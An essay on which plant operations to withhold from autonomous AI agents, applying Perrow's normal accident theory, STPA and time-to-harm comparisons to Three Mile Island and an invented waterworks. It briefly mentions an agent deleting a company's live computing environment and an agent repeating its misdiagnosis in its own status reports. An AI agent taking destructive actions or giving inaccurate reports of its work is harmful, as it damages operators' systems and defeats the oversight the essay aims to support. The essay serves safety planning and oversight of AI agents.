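# Which operational tasks should be kept from autonomous AI agents

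## Normal accidents, high-reliability organisations and AI agents

Companies and public bodies that run power stations, waterworks, chemical plants, data centres and payment systems are starting to let AI agents do part of the work. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, without a person directing each step. Its tools may let it search a log, message an engineer or send a command to a pump. An operational task is a bounded piece of work that keeps a running system in service, such as changing a setpoint, switching a line or installing a patch. Whoever operates the system decides which tools the agent gets, and therefore which operational tasks it may do alone. An essay on AIhub, a website about AI research, also places responsibility with those who grant access, because when an agent deletes a company's live computing environment,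 a person defined the permissions that made the deletion possible.

Two schools of research on industrial accidents are relevant to deciding which tasks to keep from autonomous AI agents. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his normal accident theory that certain systems will sooner or later have serious accidents however well people run them. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations argue that some organisations run such systems for decades with very few accidents.

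### What an agent does in operations

When a pump at a waterworks stops, an AI agent might read the alarm, check the last hour of pressure readings and the pump's maintenance record, identify a likely cause such as a clogged intake, and start the standby pump. Starting the standby pump is a control action, a single command that changes the state of the system. Reading the data and diagnosing the fault change nothing in the plant, though a wrong diagnosis can easily lead to a wrong command.

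Automatic devices issued commands in such plants long before AI. A thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off. A protective relay opens a circuit breaker when the current on a power line passes a limit. A script runs commands that a programmer wrote in advance. The relay is automated and an AI agent is autonomous, as the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) defines the terms in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). An automated system follows prescriptive rules with no deviations, while an autonomous one selects its actions from some assessment of the current state of its environment, usually in pursuit of goals set beforehand.

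An engineer can list beforehand what a relay will do, but nobody can do this completely for an agent, because its commands depend on its diagnosis of the fault. This makes an agent useful for faults that are not in the manual, but its commands are only as good as its diagnosis. Perrow's theory began with an accident in which trained people made a reasonable but wrong diagnosis of their plant.

### The accident at Three Mile Island

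The second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had two loops of water. The primary loop carried heat from the reactor core to the steam generators, where water in the secondary loop turned to steam and drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, with a relief valve on top, controlled the pressure in the primary loop.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the main pumps feeding water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), says the probable trigger was a faulty check valve that had let water into a unit for cleaning the secondary loop's water. Staff had already noticed the fault and tried to fix it. The turbine shut down automatically, and then the reactor. A shut-down core still gives off heat, so it needs cooling. Emergency pumps came on, but someone had closed two valves for a routine test and not reopened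 them. Paul Scharre, who retells the accident from Perrow's later book in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Center for a New American Security, 2016), adds that a repair tag covered the indicator for this part of the plant and that the operators took eight minutes to discover the problem.

Pressure in the primary loop rose, and the relief valve opened as designed to let off steam. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape through it as steam. Scharre puts this 13 seconds into the accident.

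The control panel indicated that the valve was closed. The indicator was working correctly, according to Perrow's earlier account, which is more exact and more troubling than Scharre's description of it as broken. The same valve had failed once before at this reactor, and the remedy had been an indicator that showed whether the valve had received a signal to open or close, but not its actual position. The signal to close had been sent, so no test of the indicator would have found a fault. The operators could in principle have checked the drain pipe below the valve, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and the readings there had become unreliable. Software reading the same panel would have received the same false information.

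The staff also had no way to read the water level over the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that a gauge had seemed unnecessary because the reactor vessel was always full in normal running. The staff relied on the level in the pressurizer instead and assumed that a high level there meant the core was covered. But steam forming in the core made the readings misleading, and the pressurizer level rose while the core was losing water.

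Meanwhile, an emergency system called high-pressure injection was pumping water into the primary loop. The operators saw that the pressurizer was about to fill completely, which can damage the plant and which they had been trained to avoid, so they cut the injection back to about half. When the main coolant pumps began to vibrate, they switched those off too. Both steps were reasonable for a reactor with a covered core, but here they uncovered the core and it overheated. The operators found the open relief valve two hours and twenty minutes after the accident began. In the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001), Perrow credits the insight of someone who had just arrived with preventing a complete meltdown. Over half of the core had melted. Very little radiation escaped. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem,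 compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray.

A presidential commission put most of the blame on the operators, as did Babcock and Wilcox, the company that built the reactor. Consultants working for the NRC disagreed and traced the human errors to poor equipment design, poor presentation of information, and inadequate procedures and training. Perrow goes further, arguing that the operators had to decide about the injection before anyone could know that cutting it back was wrong. Some of Babcock and Wilcox's own experts shared the operators' fear of overfilling the pressurizer. After the accident the company sent out new instructions that favoured keeping the injection on. These proved dangerous at another plant a few months later, and the revised version moved back towards the old advice.

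Perrow's claim that such an accident cannot be anticipated is harder to accept in full. Eighteen months earlier, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the same kind of valve had failed and the operators had cut the injection in the same way. That reactor was running at about nine per cent of capacity, and they found the cause before the core was damaged. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, described the whole mechanism in a memo that reached the NRC in November 1977. Engineers at Babcock and Wilcox, the manufacturer, wanted to warn every plant with this equipment, but their memo stalled inside the company. Perrow answers that warnings always outnumber accidents. Utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and he argues that the one that mattered can be identified only in hindsight. This is a convincing defence of the operators,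 who never received the memo, but a weaker one of the manufacturer, whose own staff had described the right failure in the right equipment.

### System accidents, complexity and coupling

Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and staff could easily have handled any one of the four if it had occurred on its own. Perrow calls this a system accident, or normal accident, in which several failures, perhaps quite small, interact in a way that designers did not anticipate and that procedures and training did not cover, and the interaction defeats the safeguards. In a component-failure accident, by contrast, a part fails and the damage follows a path that people can understand, even if they cannot stop it. System accidents are rare, but Perrow calls them "normal" because the possibility of one is inherent in the system's design.

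Component-failure accidents are far more common than system accidents, and Perrow regards them as preventable. He does not class Bhopal, Chernobyl, the space shuttle Challenger or the oil tanker Exxon Valdez as system accidents, because in each case designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. An operator who screened an agent's tasks only for the risk of a system accident would therefore overlook most of the ways industrial plants have killed people.

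Systems that are highly interactive and tightly coupled are prone to system accidents. In 1981 Perrow still treated these two properties as much the same thing. The later work separates them, which is an improvement because a system can have one without the other.

Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways that are unplanned and hard to see or understand at the time. When interactions are linear, as on an assembly line, problems spread in the expected sequence, and a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant, however, may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later stage, so a fault can appear where the order of production would not lead anyone to look.

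In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, and there is, in Perrow's words, "no slack or buffer or give between two items". Slack is spare time, capacity, stock or staff that lets people absorb or correct a fault. The steam generators in a Babcock and Wilcox reactor, the type at Three Mile Island, could boil dry in two or three minutes, while Perrow gives 15 minutes for one design by another firm and 30 for a second. In *Normal Accidents*, a short notice of Perrow's book, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality says that many healthcare organisations would count as complex, but only hospitals as tightly coupled, because a process that has begun there must finish within a certain time.

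The danger lies in the combination. Complexity keeps the operators from understanding what is happening, and tight coupling takes away the time in which they could have worked it out. Crossing the two properties gives Perrow's chart, here with one of the example systems in each quarter:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
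| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

A dam can fail disastrously, and the failure of one part will bring down others, but people can understand what is happening. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it can recover from them because another teacher can take the class and a dean can delay or withdraw a bad decision. An assembly line has both advantages, since its failures are easy to understand and leave room for recovery. A nuclear plant has neither, and Perrow recommends drastically redesigning or abandoning systems of this kind if their failure could kill hundreds of people at once.

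The chart has no units on either axis, but Perrow lists signs of complexity, such as shared connections, and of tight coupling, such as processes that cannot be delayed. A system's position can also change. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled once separation rules and narrow routes kept aircraft apart, and jet engines are more linear than piston engines. Because the chart classifies whole systems, it cannot by itself determine which tasks an agent may do within one. The tasks at a nuclear plant, for example, include ordering office supplies as well as running the reactor.

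Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied the same kind of system and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They looked at US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian nuclear plant, which had avoided catastrophe despite many thousands of opportunities for one. They credited constant training, learning from small failures and a willingness to let whoever knows most take charge in an emergency. That willingness answers one of Perrow's main arguments, that tight coupling requires central control, complexity requires decisions by the people closest to the fault, and an organisation can hardly have both. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, the high-reliability researchers found structures that centralise or decentralise authority as the situation requires,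 and the safety records of the Navy's carriers and submarines are their best evidence. The two schools still dispute how far such records generalise.

### Perrow's theory and AI

The early applications of Perrow's theory to AI concerned weapons. Scharre's 2016 report, which cites John Borrie's earlier work on catastrophic accidents in complex systems, argues that accidents with autonomous weapons may be unlikely in any given year but are inevitable over a long enough period. Autonomy also makes each accident worse, because a drone that mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones can go on attacking until its ammunition runs out, whereas a person who has to approve every target can stop after the first mistake. Scharre adds that a whole fleet running the same software can make the same error everywhere at once, while different people in the same situation make different errors. This difference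 matters well beyond weapons. UNIDIR, also in 2016, doubted that pairing the machine with a person would be enough, because aerospace research had found that more autonomy can add to the operator's mental workload and make it hard to understand what the system is doing when time is short.

*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) extended the argument to AI in general. Maas describes AI systems as opaque, often tightly coupled, and fast enough that an error may be over before a supervisor can step in. Safety features can add to the risk, since every monitor or automatic cut-out is another part that can fail unnoticed or react in an unforeseen way. Learning from near misses is also a problem. Davis-Besse was recognisable as one afterwards, but Maas observes that for some AI applications it may be unclear what a near miss would look like. The paper makes an exception for AI systems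 whose output passes through a slow human institution, such as a court deciding on a sentence, because the delay provides slack in which people can catch the error.

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) place the AI of the time on Perrow's chart as highly complex but still loosely coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expect future AI to move towards the complex, tightly coupled quarter, where Perrow put nuclear plants. Maas had written five years earlier that emerging AI systems already met all the relevant criteria. He was thinking largely of software in trading, cyberspace and war, while Bianchi and colleagues were thinking largely of language models and voice assistants. How tightly a model is coupled depends on what its output is connected to, so the same model can be loosely coupled in one job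 and tightly coupled in another.

Bianchi and colleagues also add availability and incompleteness to Perrow's two properties. Few organisations can build a reactor, but anyone with ordinary hardware can run many AI models, so the possible points of failure are spread across the world. This is a problem for the high-reliability school, because every new user adds to the number of organisations that would have to be extremely dependable. AI models are also incomplete. They work only up to some level of accuracy, on data resembling their training data, whereas a finished reactor should work whenever conditions are normal, and Bianchi and colleagues ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80 per cent of the time.

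Some of this early work uses "normal accident" more loosely than Perrow did. UNIDIR and Bianchi and colleagues both cite Chernobyl in support of the theory, but Perrow did not count Chernobyl as a system accident. The 2023 paper also assumes that AI systems are too specialised to start on tasks they were not designed for. This is no longer true of an agent with a general set of tools and permission to issue commands.

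To keep coupling low in a car that combines self-driving software with a language model, Bianchi and colleagues suggest that a screen ask the user to confirm an operation before the car performs it. This pause creates slack only if the user has the time and information to judge the request. Operators at Three Mile Island lacked such information for the first two hours, because their panel showed a valve as closed when it was open.

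## How to rate a task for complexity and coupling

Perrow's chart rates whole industries, which is too coarse for deciding what an agent may do, but his own work gives grounds for rating a smaller unit. *Normal Accidents* (1999) warns that, strictly speaking, only interactions are linear or complex, not systems. Linear interactions far outnumber complex ones even in the systems at the dangerous corner of the chart. Most of the work in a nuclear plant therefore doesn't involve the complex interactions that put the plant in that corner.

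A better unit to rate is the operational task, broken down into its control actions, because those are the commands an agent sends to the equipment. "Running the chlorine plant" is too broad because it covers both reading a log and changing a dose. A task is narrow enough when a rater can list all its commands on one page. The rater then works out which commands could do harm, how complex the interactions around them are, and how tightly they are coupled. These ratings place the task on Perrow's chart. They don't cover how bad the worst outcome would be or whether anyone could reverse it, which also matter when an operator decides whether an agent may do the task.

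### Which commands could do harm

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards in systems that contain a lot of software. An analyst using STPA does not assume that something has to break before an accident can happen. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, define an unsafe control action as one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. For every command in the task, the rater asks four questions:

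- Does harm follow if the agent does not give the command?
- Does harm follow if the agent gives it?
- Does harm follow if the command comes too early, too late or out of order?
- Does harm follow if its effect stops too soon or lasts too long?

The handbook's worked example is an aircraft's automatic brake. If the brake does not come on after landing, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. If it comes on during take-off, the aircraft may fail to reach flying speed. It may also come on too late after touchdown, or release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. The question about duration applies only to commands that last for a period of time. If "start braking" and "stop braking" are separate commands, the rater asks instead whether each comes too early or too late.

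Many commands also carry a quantity, so the rater has to consider whether it could be too much, too little or in the wrong direction. Uneven braking, for instance, turns the aircraft. Leveson and Thomas say that the four categories are provably complete, but a rater who has worked through all of them can still overlook a context, and the context usually determines whether a command is unsafe. Engineers would not have built a command that was unsafe in every situation, so each answer needs a "while" or a "when". An operator can act on "lowers the chlorine dose while rain is washing dirt into the river", but not on "lowers the chlorine dose wrongly".

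The rater ignores safeguards at this stage. Leveson and Thomas list the missing brake command as unsafe even though the pilots can brake by hand, because the backup may not work or may not suit the situation. People who want to give an agent more access will be tempted to answer "no harm" because an alarm would go off or an operator would notice. That answer assumes there would be enough time to prevent the harm, which the rater tests later, when rating the coupling.

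The question about a missing command is probably the easiest to neglect, because people worry more about what an agent will do than about what it will fail to do. But once an agent takes over a job, the person who used to do it stops watching, so an agent that does nothing can be as dangerous as one that does the wrong thing.

Rating the two directions of a command separately can help. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that low-ranking crew members on US Navy aircraft carriers may decide to abort a landing, but not to let one go ahead. A waterworks could likewise rate "start the standby pump" separately from "stop the standby pump". If all four answers are "no" for every command in a task, the task needs no further rating.

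### Perrow's signs of complexity

The rater goes through eight signs of complexity for the commands that could do harm. Perrow pairs each sign with its opposite in a linear system. The questions in the right-hand column adapt the signs to a single task, and a "yes" always points towards complexity.

| Sign of complexity | Sign of linearity | Question about the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical proximity | Equipment kept apart | Could a leak, heat or fire here reach something unrelated? |
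| Common-cause links | Dedicated connections | Does one part, supply or reading serve several things that people count as independent? |
| Interconnected subsystems | Separate subsystems | Does the command change conditions in another part of the plant? |
| Limited substitution | Easy substitution | Would the plant struggle to replace the equipment, material or person the task relies on? |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops | Will other equipment react to the result and change it again? |
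| Interacting controls | Separate, single-purpose controls | Can another person or device alter the same thing at the same time? |
| Indirect information | Direct information | Do staff infer what matters from some other measurement? |
| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding | Are there conditions in which staff cannot predict the effect? |

Parts of a system can affect each other just because they are close together, even if no designer linked them. Perrow's book describes how this happened on the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which grazed a submerged wreck while travelling up the Mississippi near New Orleans. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the warmth, and leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room. There it evaporated, and the gas exploded.

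Common-cause links, which Perrow calls common-mode connections, matter because one cause can disable a system and its backups together. Dulac and colleagues describe a three-engined Lockheed airliner that lost oil pressure in all its engines at once because mechanics had fitted a new oil plug to each engine without the rubber ring that seals it. The extra engines gave no protection because the same workshop habit had affected all three.

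Indirect information and limited understanding often go together. Perrow's book gives an example from the start-up of a chemical plant, where operators had to reduce the fuel gas pressure and judged the result by a temperature further along. The written procedure relied on the temperature following the pressure. After a serious accident, an engineer at the plant explained that over part of the range it did not, because the surplus fuel passed through unburned. Operators who watched the temperature as instructed could therefore easily misjudge the pressure.

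Leveson writes in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, a study of a 2014 explosion at a Dutch chemical plant, that any controller, human or automated, works from a model of the process's current state, and that accidents often follow when the model no longer matches the process. For example, a controller may believe that a reactor contains its catalyst when it does not. An AI agent also has such a model, in some form, and can correct it only from the readings it gets.

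Two kinds of task look more complex than they are. The first is a long, complicated job whose steps follow in order. Perrow counts the production of medicines and F-16 fighter aircraft as linear. The second is a job with an obvious danger outside the normal sequence. A crane operator who sees the hoist give way above a boiler knows what will happen next. Because the interaction is visible, it does not make the task complex, however much harm it does.

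Perrow sets no cut-off, so the operator has to choose one. Four "yes" answers out of eight is a reasonable starting point. The operator could also reasonably treat a task as complex whenever both indirect information and limited understanding apply, because together they can let a wrong diagnosis go uncorrected for a long time. These cut-offs are conventions, not based on any study, and an operator who writes down different ones in advance will do no worse.

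### Signs of tight coupling, and a comparison of times

Perrow describes a tightly coupled process as one in which the work cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, and only one method leads to the result. There is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff, and the only buffers and substitutes are those the designers put in beforehand. In a loosely coupled process, people can often find others on the spot. Improvising is sometimes possible even in a nuclear plant, but it takes luck that a plant cannot count on. At Three Mile Island the staff kept the coolant moving with two pumps that nobody had designed for cooling a core. One failed rather quickly and the other ran for days.

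According to Perrow's book, designers of loosely coupled systems tend to leave out even quite obvious safety devices when they expect that a fix will always turn up. A rater who finds plenty of slack should still check that someone has provided a way to stop the process.

The list has a practical weakness, which is that two people can look at the same plant and disagree about whether its slack is "little". Minutes and hours are easier to argue about. The following comparison is this reference's own, and neither Perrow nor Leveson proposes it. Coupling is tight when

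*time to notice + time to diagnose + time to undo > time until harm.*

The rater counts time from when the agent gives the wrong command or, if the agent omits a command, from when it was due. The rater uses the longest plausible times for the left side and the shortest for the right, in keeping with STPA's worst-case rule.

Three Mile Island provides a rough check. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valves that kept emergency water from the steam generators, which could boil dry in two or three minutes. Noticing alone took longer than the time available, so the coupling was tight. In the design with more water, for which Perrow gives 30 minutes, the same staff could have made the same mistake, noticed it after eight minutes, and still had more than twenty minutes to open the valves.

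Raters can easily underestimate the left side. The time to notice has to depend on a person or instrument independent of the agent, because an agent that has misread the situation will repeat the misreading in its own status report. "Undo" means stopping the harm, which may take much longer than restoring the old value. When nothing can stop the harm, the time to undo is infinite and the coupling is tight whatever the other figures are. Perrow's six signs are a useful check on the result. If the times indicate loose coupling but most of the signs indicate tight coupling, one of the estimates is probably too optimistic.

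Complexity and coupling can also change during the work. On 28 November 2004, gas from a damaged well made the sea "boil" around Snorre A, a Norwegian offshore platform with 261 people on board. The drilling crew had been preparing the well for reuse, which the planners had not considered particularly complex or dangerous. According to a 2010 review of accident theories by SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, the crew then needed to pump heavy drilling mud into the well to control it. A supply vessel bringing more mud could have ignited the gas. The pumps needed the main power supply, which the crew had shut down for fear of igniting the gas.

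SINTEF concludes that complexity and coupling may be more changeable than Perrow implied. The psychologist Karl Weick had made a similar point about the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets in fog at an unusually crowded airport in Tenerife. Raters should therefore assess each task twice, once for normal running and once with a named fault already present, such as a broken pump or a lost sensor. They should use the worse rating unless the operator is sure it will withdraw the agent's access as soon as the fault appears.

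### Two tasks at a waterworks

This example applies the whole procedure to an invented waterworks, using illustrative times. Three pumps draw water from a river, and the town needs two of them running at any moment. The works filters the water, adds chlorine to kill germs, and holds the water in a contact tank for 30 minutes so that the chlorine can act. An analyser at the tank's outlet measures how much chlorine is left. The first homes receive the water 20 minutes after it leaves the tank. If something goes wrong, staff can close the outlet and supply the town from a reserve tank for a few hours.

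Suppose the operator is thinking of giving an agent two tasks: rescheduling pump maintenance and changing the chlorine dose.

The main command in rescheduling is to move an inspection to another date. A pump with a worn bearing may break down if the agent fails to bring its inspection forward, or if it postpones the inspection. The order of inspections also matters, because a crew that takes a second pump apart before the first is back in service leaves the town with only one working pump. The fourth question does not apply because a calendar date has no duration.

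Changing the dose also takes one command, which sets the amount of chlorine per litre. Germs may survive if the agent doesn't raise the dose when the river turns muddy, raises it too late, or lowers it at the wrong time. A dose far above what is needed can make the water unfit to drink. A high dose that was right during a storm does harm if it stays in place too long afterwards.

Both tasks can do harm, so both need a rating for complexity.

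| Sign of complexity | Rescheduling pump maintenance | Changing the chlorine dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical proximity | No | No: the dosing pumps have their own room |
| Common-cause links | Yes: one calendar covers all three pumps | Yes: the dose controller and the alarm use the same analyser |
| Interconnected subsystems | No | Yes: the right dose depends on the river, the filters and the flow |
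| Limited substitution | No: the third pump can take over | Yes: no other disinfectant is ready |
| Feedback loops | No | Yes: a controller adjusts the dose after each reading |
| Interacting controls | No: only the planner edits the calendar | Yes: changing the pump speed changes the dose per litre |
| Indirect information | Yes: staff infer wear from vibration | Yes: staff measure chlorine, not germs |
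| Limited understanding | No | No in dry weather, yes after a storm |

Rescheduling has two of the eight signs of complexity. Changing the dose has six, or seven after a storm. With the cut-off at four, rescheduling is linear and changing the dose is complex.

Suppose the maintenance planner checks the calendar every day at noon and crews start at seven in the morning. Suppose also that staff need 20 minutes to find out whether a low chlorine reading comes from the dose or a faulty analyser, and five minutes to close the outlet.

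| | Evening change to the next morning's work | Change at least three days ahead | Wrong chlorine dose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | 17 hours | 24 hours | 35 minutes |
| Diagnose | 1 hour | 1 hour | 20 minutes |
| Undo | 1 hour | 1 hour | 5 minutes |
| **Total** | **19 hours** | **26 hours** | **60 minutes** |
| Time until harm | 12 hours | 72 hours | 50 minutes |
| Coupling | Tight | Loose | Tight |

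The chlorine figures are close, mainly because badly dosed water spends 30 minutes in the tank before reaching the analyser. The analyser then takes five minutes to raise an alarm. By the time staff close the outlet, the first homes have had the water for ten minutes.

The two columns for maintenance show that the same command is tightly coupled at short notice and loosely coupled three days ahead. If the agent changes the next day's work at seven in the evening, the crew may take the second pump apart five hours before the planner looks at the calendar. An operator who lets the agent schedule maintenance without a minimum notice period would be giving it the tightly coupled task as well as the loosely coupled one. The right notice period also depends on which pumps are working. If one is already broken, inspecting another takes a pump the town needs out of service, and the loosely coupled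 rating no longer holds.

An operator can also change a rating by changing the plant. A second analyser just after the dosing point would cut the time to notice a wrong dose from 35 minutes to five. The total would fall to 30 minutes, well within the 50 available. The analyser would catch a mistyped or absurd dose, but not a normal dose in unusually dirty water, because the dirt uses up the chlorine later, in the tank. The total for that error would still be 60 minutes, so the task remains tightly coupled.

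Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic about such improvements because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy (spare parts and backup systems), which adds complexity. They argue that the most cost-effective measures often make a system simpler or more loosely coupled. Their example is air traffic control, which divides its work by sector and phase of flight and strictly limits what passes between the parts. An engineer can use a task's rating to decide where to look for a similar division. In this waterworks, the problem is the 30-minute delay between adding the chlorine and measuring it.

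### Are the ratings too vague?

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins (1999) argues that Perrow's concepts are ill-defined, that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, and that it has very little relevance to policy. SINTEF lists similar complaints, namely that complexity and coupling are so vague that researchers can hardly test the theory, and so hard to measure that they are difficult to use for monitoring risk. A table of yes-or-no ratings might only hide these problems.

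Some evidence suggests that people can measure part of the list. In *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, Sammarco (2005) drew a computer system's requirements as a diagram of inputs and outputs joined by arrows. He could then count three of Perrow's signs: interconnections, common-cause links and interacting controls. For example, the number of separate paths through the diagram measures interconnection. The only earlier attempt he knew of to put the theory into numbers was Wolf's index for oil refineries.

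Sammarco then had 32 volunteers operate a simulation of an office lighting system. Each used a simpler and a more complex version, in varying order, and rated how predictable, observable and usable the system was. He discarded the answers of four who had given almost everything top marks. Five of the 15 counts he tried rose as the ratings fell. In one scenario, the median predictability score was 4.38 out of 5 for the simpler version and 2.42 for the more complex one.

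This is a fair answer to the claim that nobody can measure complexity at all, but it is far from showing that a high count predicts accidents. Sammarco tested one harmless system on a fairly uniform group of volunteers, most of them in technical jobs, and recorded their impressions. He says that nobody can predict outcomes from the counts alone. He also measured none of the signs of coupling, so raters have to judge coupling by the comparison of times instead.

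Nobody knows how to count some of the signs, so it is best to write down a threshold for each of these before rating anything. "Limited substitution" could mean that finding a replacement part takes longer than the plant can run without it. "Indirect information" could mean that no instrument measures what causes the harm. Two or three people, at least one of them from outside the team that wants to use the agent, then rate the task independently and compare their answers for each sign. If they disagree about a fact, such as whether the alarm and the controller share an analyser, they can settle it by checking the drawings. If they interpreted a threshold differently, they rewrite it. If they still disagree, the cautious course is to record the worse answer, because experts who cannot agree on what a command will do have a limited understanding of the system.

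Raters can agree and still be wrong. Several engineers from the firm that built the reactor at Three Mile Island would probably have agreed that it needed no gauge for the water level over the core. An outside rater helps, but only if they are willing to ask questions that sound ignorant.

Hindsight can also distort ratings. After an accident, anyone can find the connection that caused it and claim that the system was complex all along. Leveson warns against accident reports full of "could have" and "should have" because they judge people by information that became important only later. An operator can guard against hindsight in ratings by dating each one, finishing it before the agent gets access, and keeping the original when someone revises it.

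Tasks that have never caused trouble are also worth rating. Perrow complains that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame them without looking at the plants that had both and ran safely. If the uneventful tasks at a waterworks have as many signs of complexity as the ones that went wrong, the operator cannot use the list to tell them apart.

One part of the objection can't be fully answered. No rater can list the interactions that will cause a system accident, because such an accident is by definition one that nobody anticipated. But a rater can record the conditions that make such interactions likely. For example, anyone with the plans of the Dauntless Colocotronis could have seen that an oil tank shared a wall with the pump room and that a shaft ran from the pump room into the engine room, even though nobody on the ship could have predicted the route the oil would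 take.

Hopkins's point that Perrow's theory covers only a small category of accidents is easier to answer, because the procedure does not rest on Perrow alone. A wrong command to a dam's gates can flood a valley even if the system is simple, and answering the four STPA questions will reveal that hazard. As for policy, Perrow's remedy for the worst systems was to redesign or abandon them. Few operators can do that, but they can withhold a particular command from an agent.

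### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Dulac and colleagues raise the more basic objection that Perrow and the high-reliability researchers both assume accidents start with something failing. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a component meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is a property of the whole system, so nobody can establish it by examining a single component, such as a valve.

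Leveson and Thomas's main example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during the descent, the sensors in them produced a brief false signal, as such sensors do. As its programmers had intended, the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, at a height Leveson and Thomas put at 40 metres. Both the legs and the software worked, but the spacecraft crashed because nobody had considered how they would interact.

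People can also be reliable but unsafe. The operators at Three Mile Island followed their training when they cut back the water injection. In other accidents, operators have prevented a disaster by ignoring the procedure, which makes them unreliable in the strict sense but safe.

The distinction matters for agents because the figures vendors and operators have are usually about reliability. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that a model's benchmark scores, even those labelled "safety" or "alignment", describe a component, and that good scores are necessary but do not establish that the system around the model is safe. An agent that carries out 99.9 per cent of its instructions correctly will almost always set the wrong chlorine dose if the instructed dose is wrong for that day's river. A high success rate is therefore no reason to change any answer in the complexity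 table. Wrong commands may be rarer, but staff have no extra time to respond once the agent has sent one.

Perrow defines a system accident in terms of failures, so the criticism of his theory is fair. It applies much less to his checklists, because proximity, feedback loops and indirect information describe how a system is arranged, whether or not any part has broken. A rater can also use the STPA questions without assuming a failure, for example by asking what happens if the agent lowers the dose during a storm when the agent, the pump and the analyser are all working properly.

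Rating tasks one at a time can still miss how they combine, as the capsizing of a car ferry at Zeebrugge shows. Dulac and colleagues reproduce an analysis by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, in which separate groups made decisions about the design of the ship, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decision may have seemed sensible to the group that made it, but no group could see how its decision would combine with the others.

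The waterworks has a small version of the same problem. Suppose the agent may reschedule maintenance three days ahead, and someone extends this permission from pumps to instruments. Moving the chlorine analyser's service looks like the same task but is riskier, because an analyser that goes too long without service may drift and show a normal level when the chlorine is low. Staff who should notice a wrong dose within 35 minutes could then take days. Raters can catch some of these cases by asking whether each task affects a time they relied on when rating another.

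## What industrial accident records show

If Perrow is right, plants with complex interactions and tight coupling should have more accidents than plants that are simple or have slack. He argued this from case studies, which can show how an accident unfolded but not whether such accidents happen more often in one kind of plant than in another. Testing that requires counting accidents at many plants over the same years and measuring how complex and how tightly coupled each plant is. Few researchers have tried this, and the main attempt concerns oil refineries in the United States.

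### Wolf's refinery studies

Frederick Wolf tested the theory in a doctoral thesis in 2000, using 36 refineries and the years 1992 to 1997. To put a number on complexity, he treated a refinery as a set of processes with pipes between them. The points where pipes and processes meet, which he called nodes, are also where staff monitor and control quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. Wolf counted the states that each quantity could take and multiplied all the counts together:

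*complexity = the product of the number of possible states of every quantity, at every node, in every process.*

The result is the largest number of different conditions the refinery could be in. Suppose staff watch three quantities at each node, and each can be low, normal or high. One node has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible states, and ten nodes have 27 to the tenth power, or about 206 trillion. Nobody who works there will ever see more than a tiny fraction of them, which is roughly what Perrow meant by interactions that people cannot foresee.

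Wolf measured coupling much more roughly, by the type of manufacturing process. He counted continuous processes as tightly coupled and batch or partly batch processes as more loosely coupled.

He then compared these ratings with each refinery's accidents. Sammarco reports that the refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous material. Wolf followed the thesis with a journal article, *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), in which he describes a statistical test of the theory and notes that there had been very few such tests since Perrow's book came out in 1984.

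In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) examined where tight coupling comes from. He counted releases at 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 that exceeded the "reportable quantity", the amount of a substance at which a company must notify the authorities. He found a statistically significant relation (p = .01) between a refinery's resources and its releases. If the two were unrelated, a relation at least that strong would appear by chance in about one in a hundred such studies. The p-value does not measure how many extra releases a poorly funded refinery should expect.

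Wolf inferred, plausibly, that tight coupling may come from managers' decisions under budget pressure as well as from the manufacturing process. A refinery that halves its night shift takes longer to notice a fault, and one that stops using a storage tank between two units lets a fault reach the next unit sooner. Both changes tighten the coupling even though the chemistry is the same. An operator should therefore rate a task again after a budget cut. Operators also bring in AI agents partly to save on staff, so an agent's arrival may tighten the coupling of the tasks it takes over.

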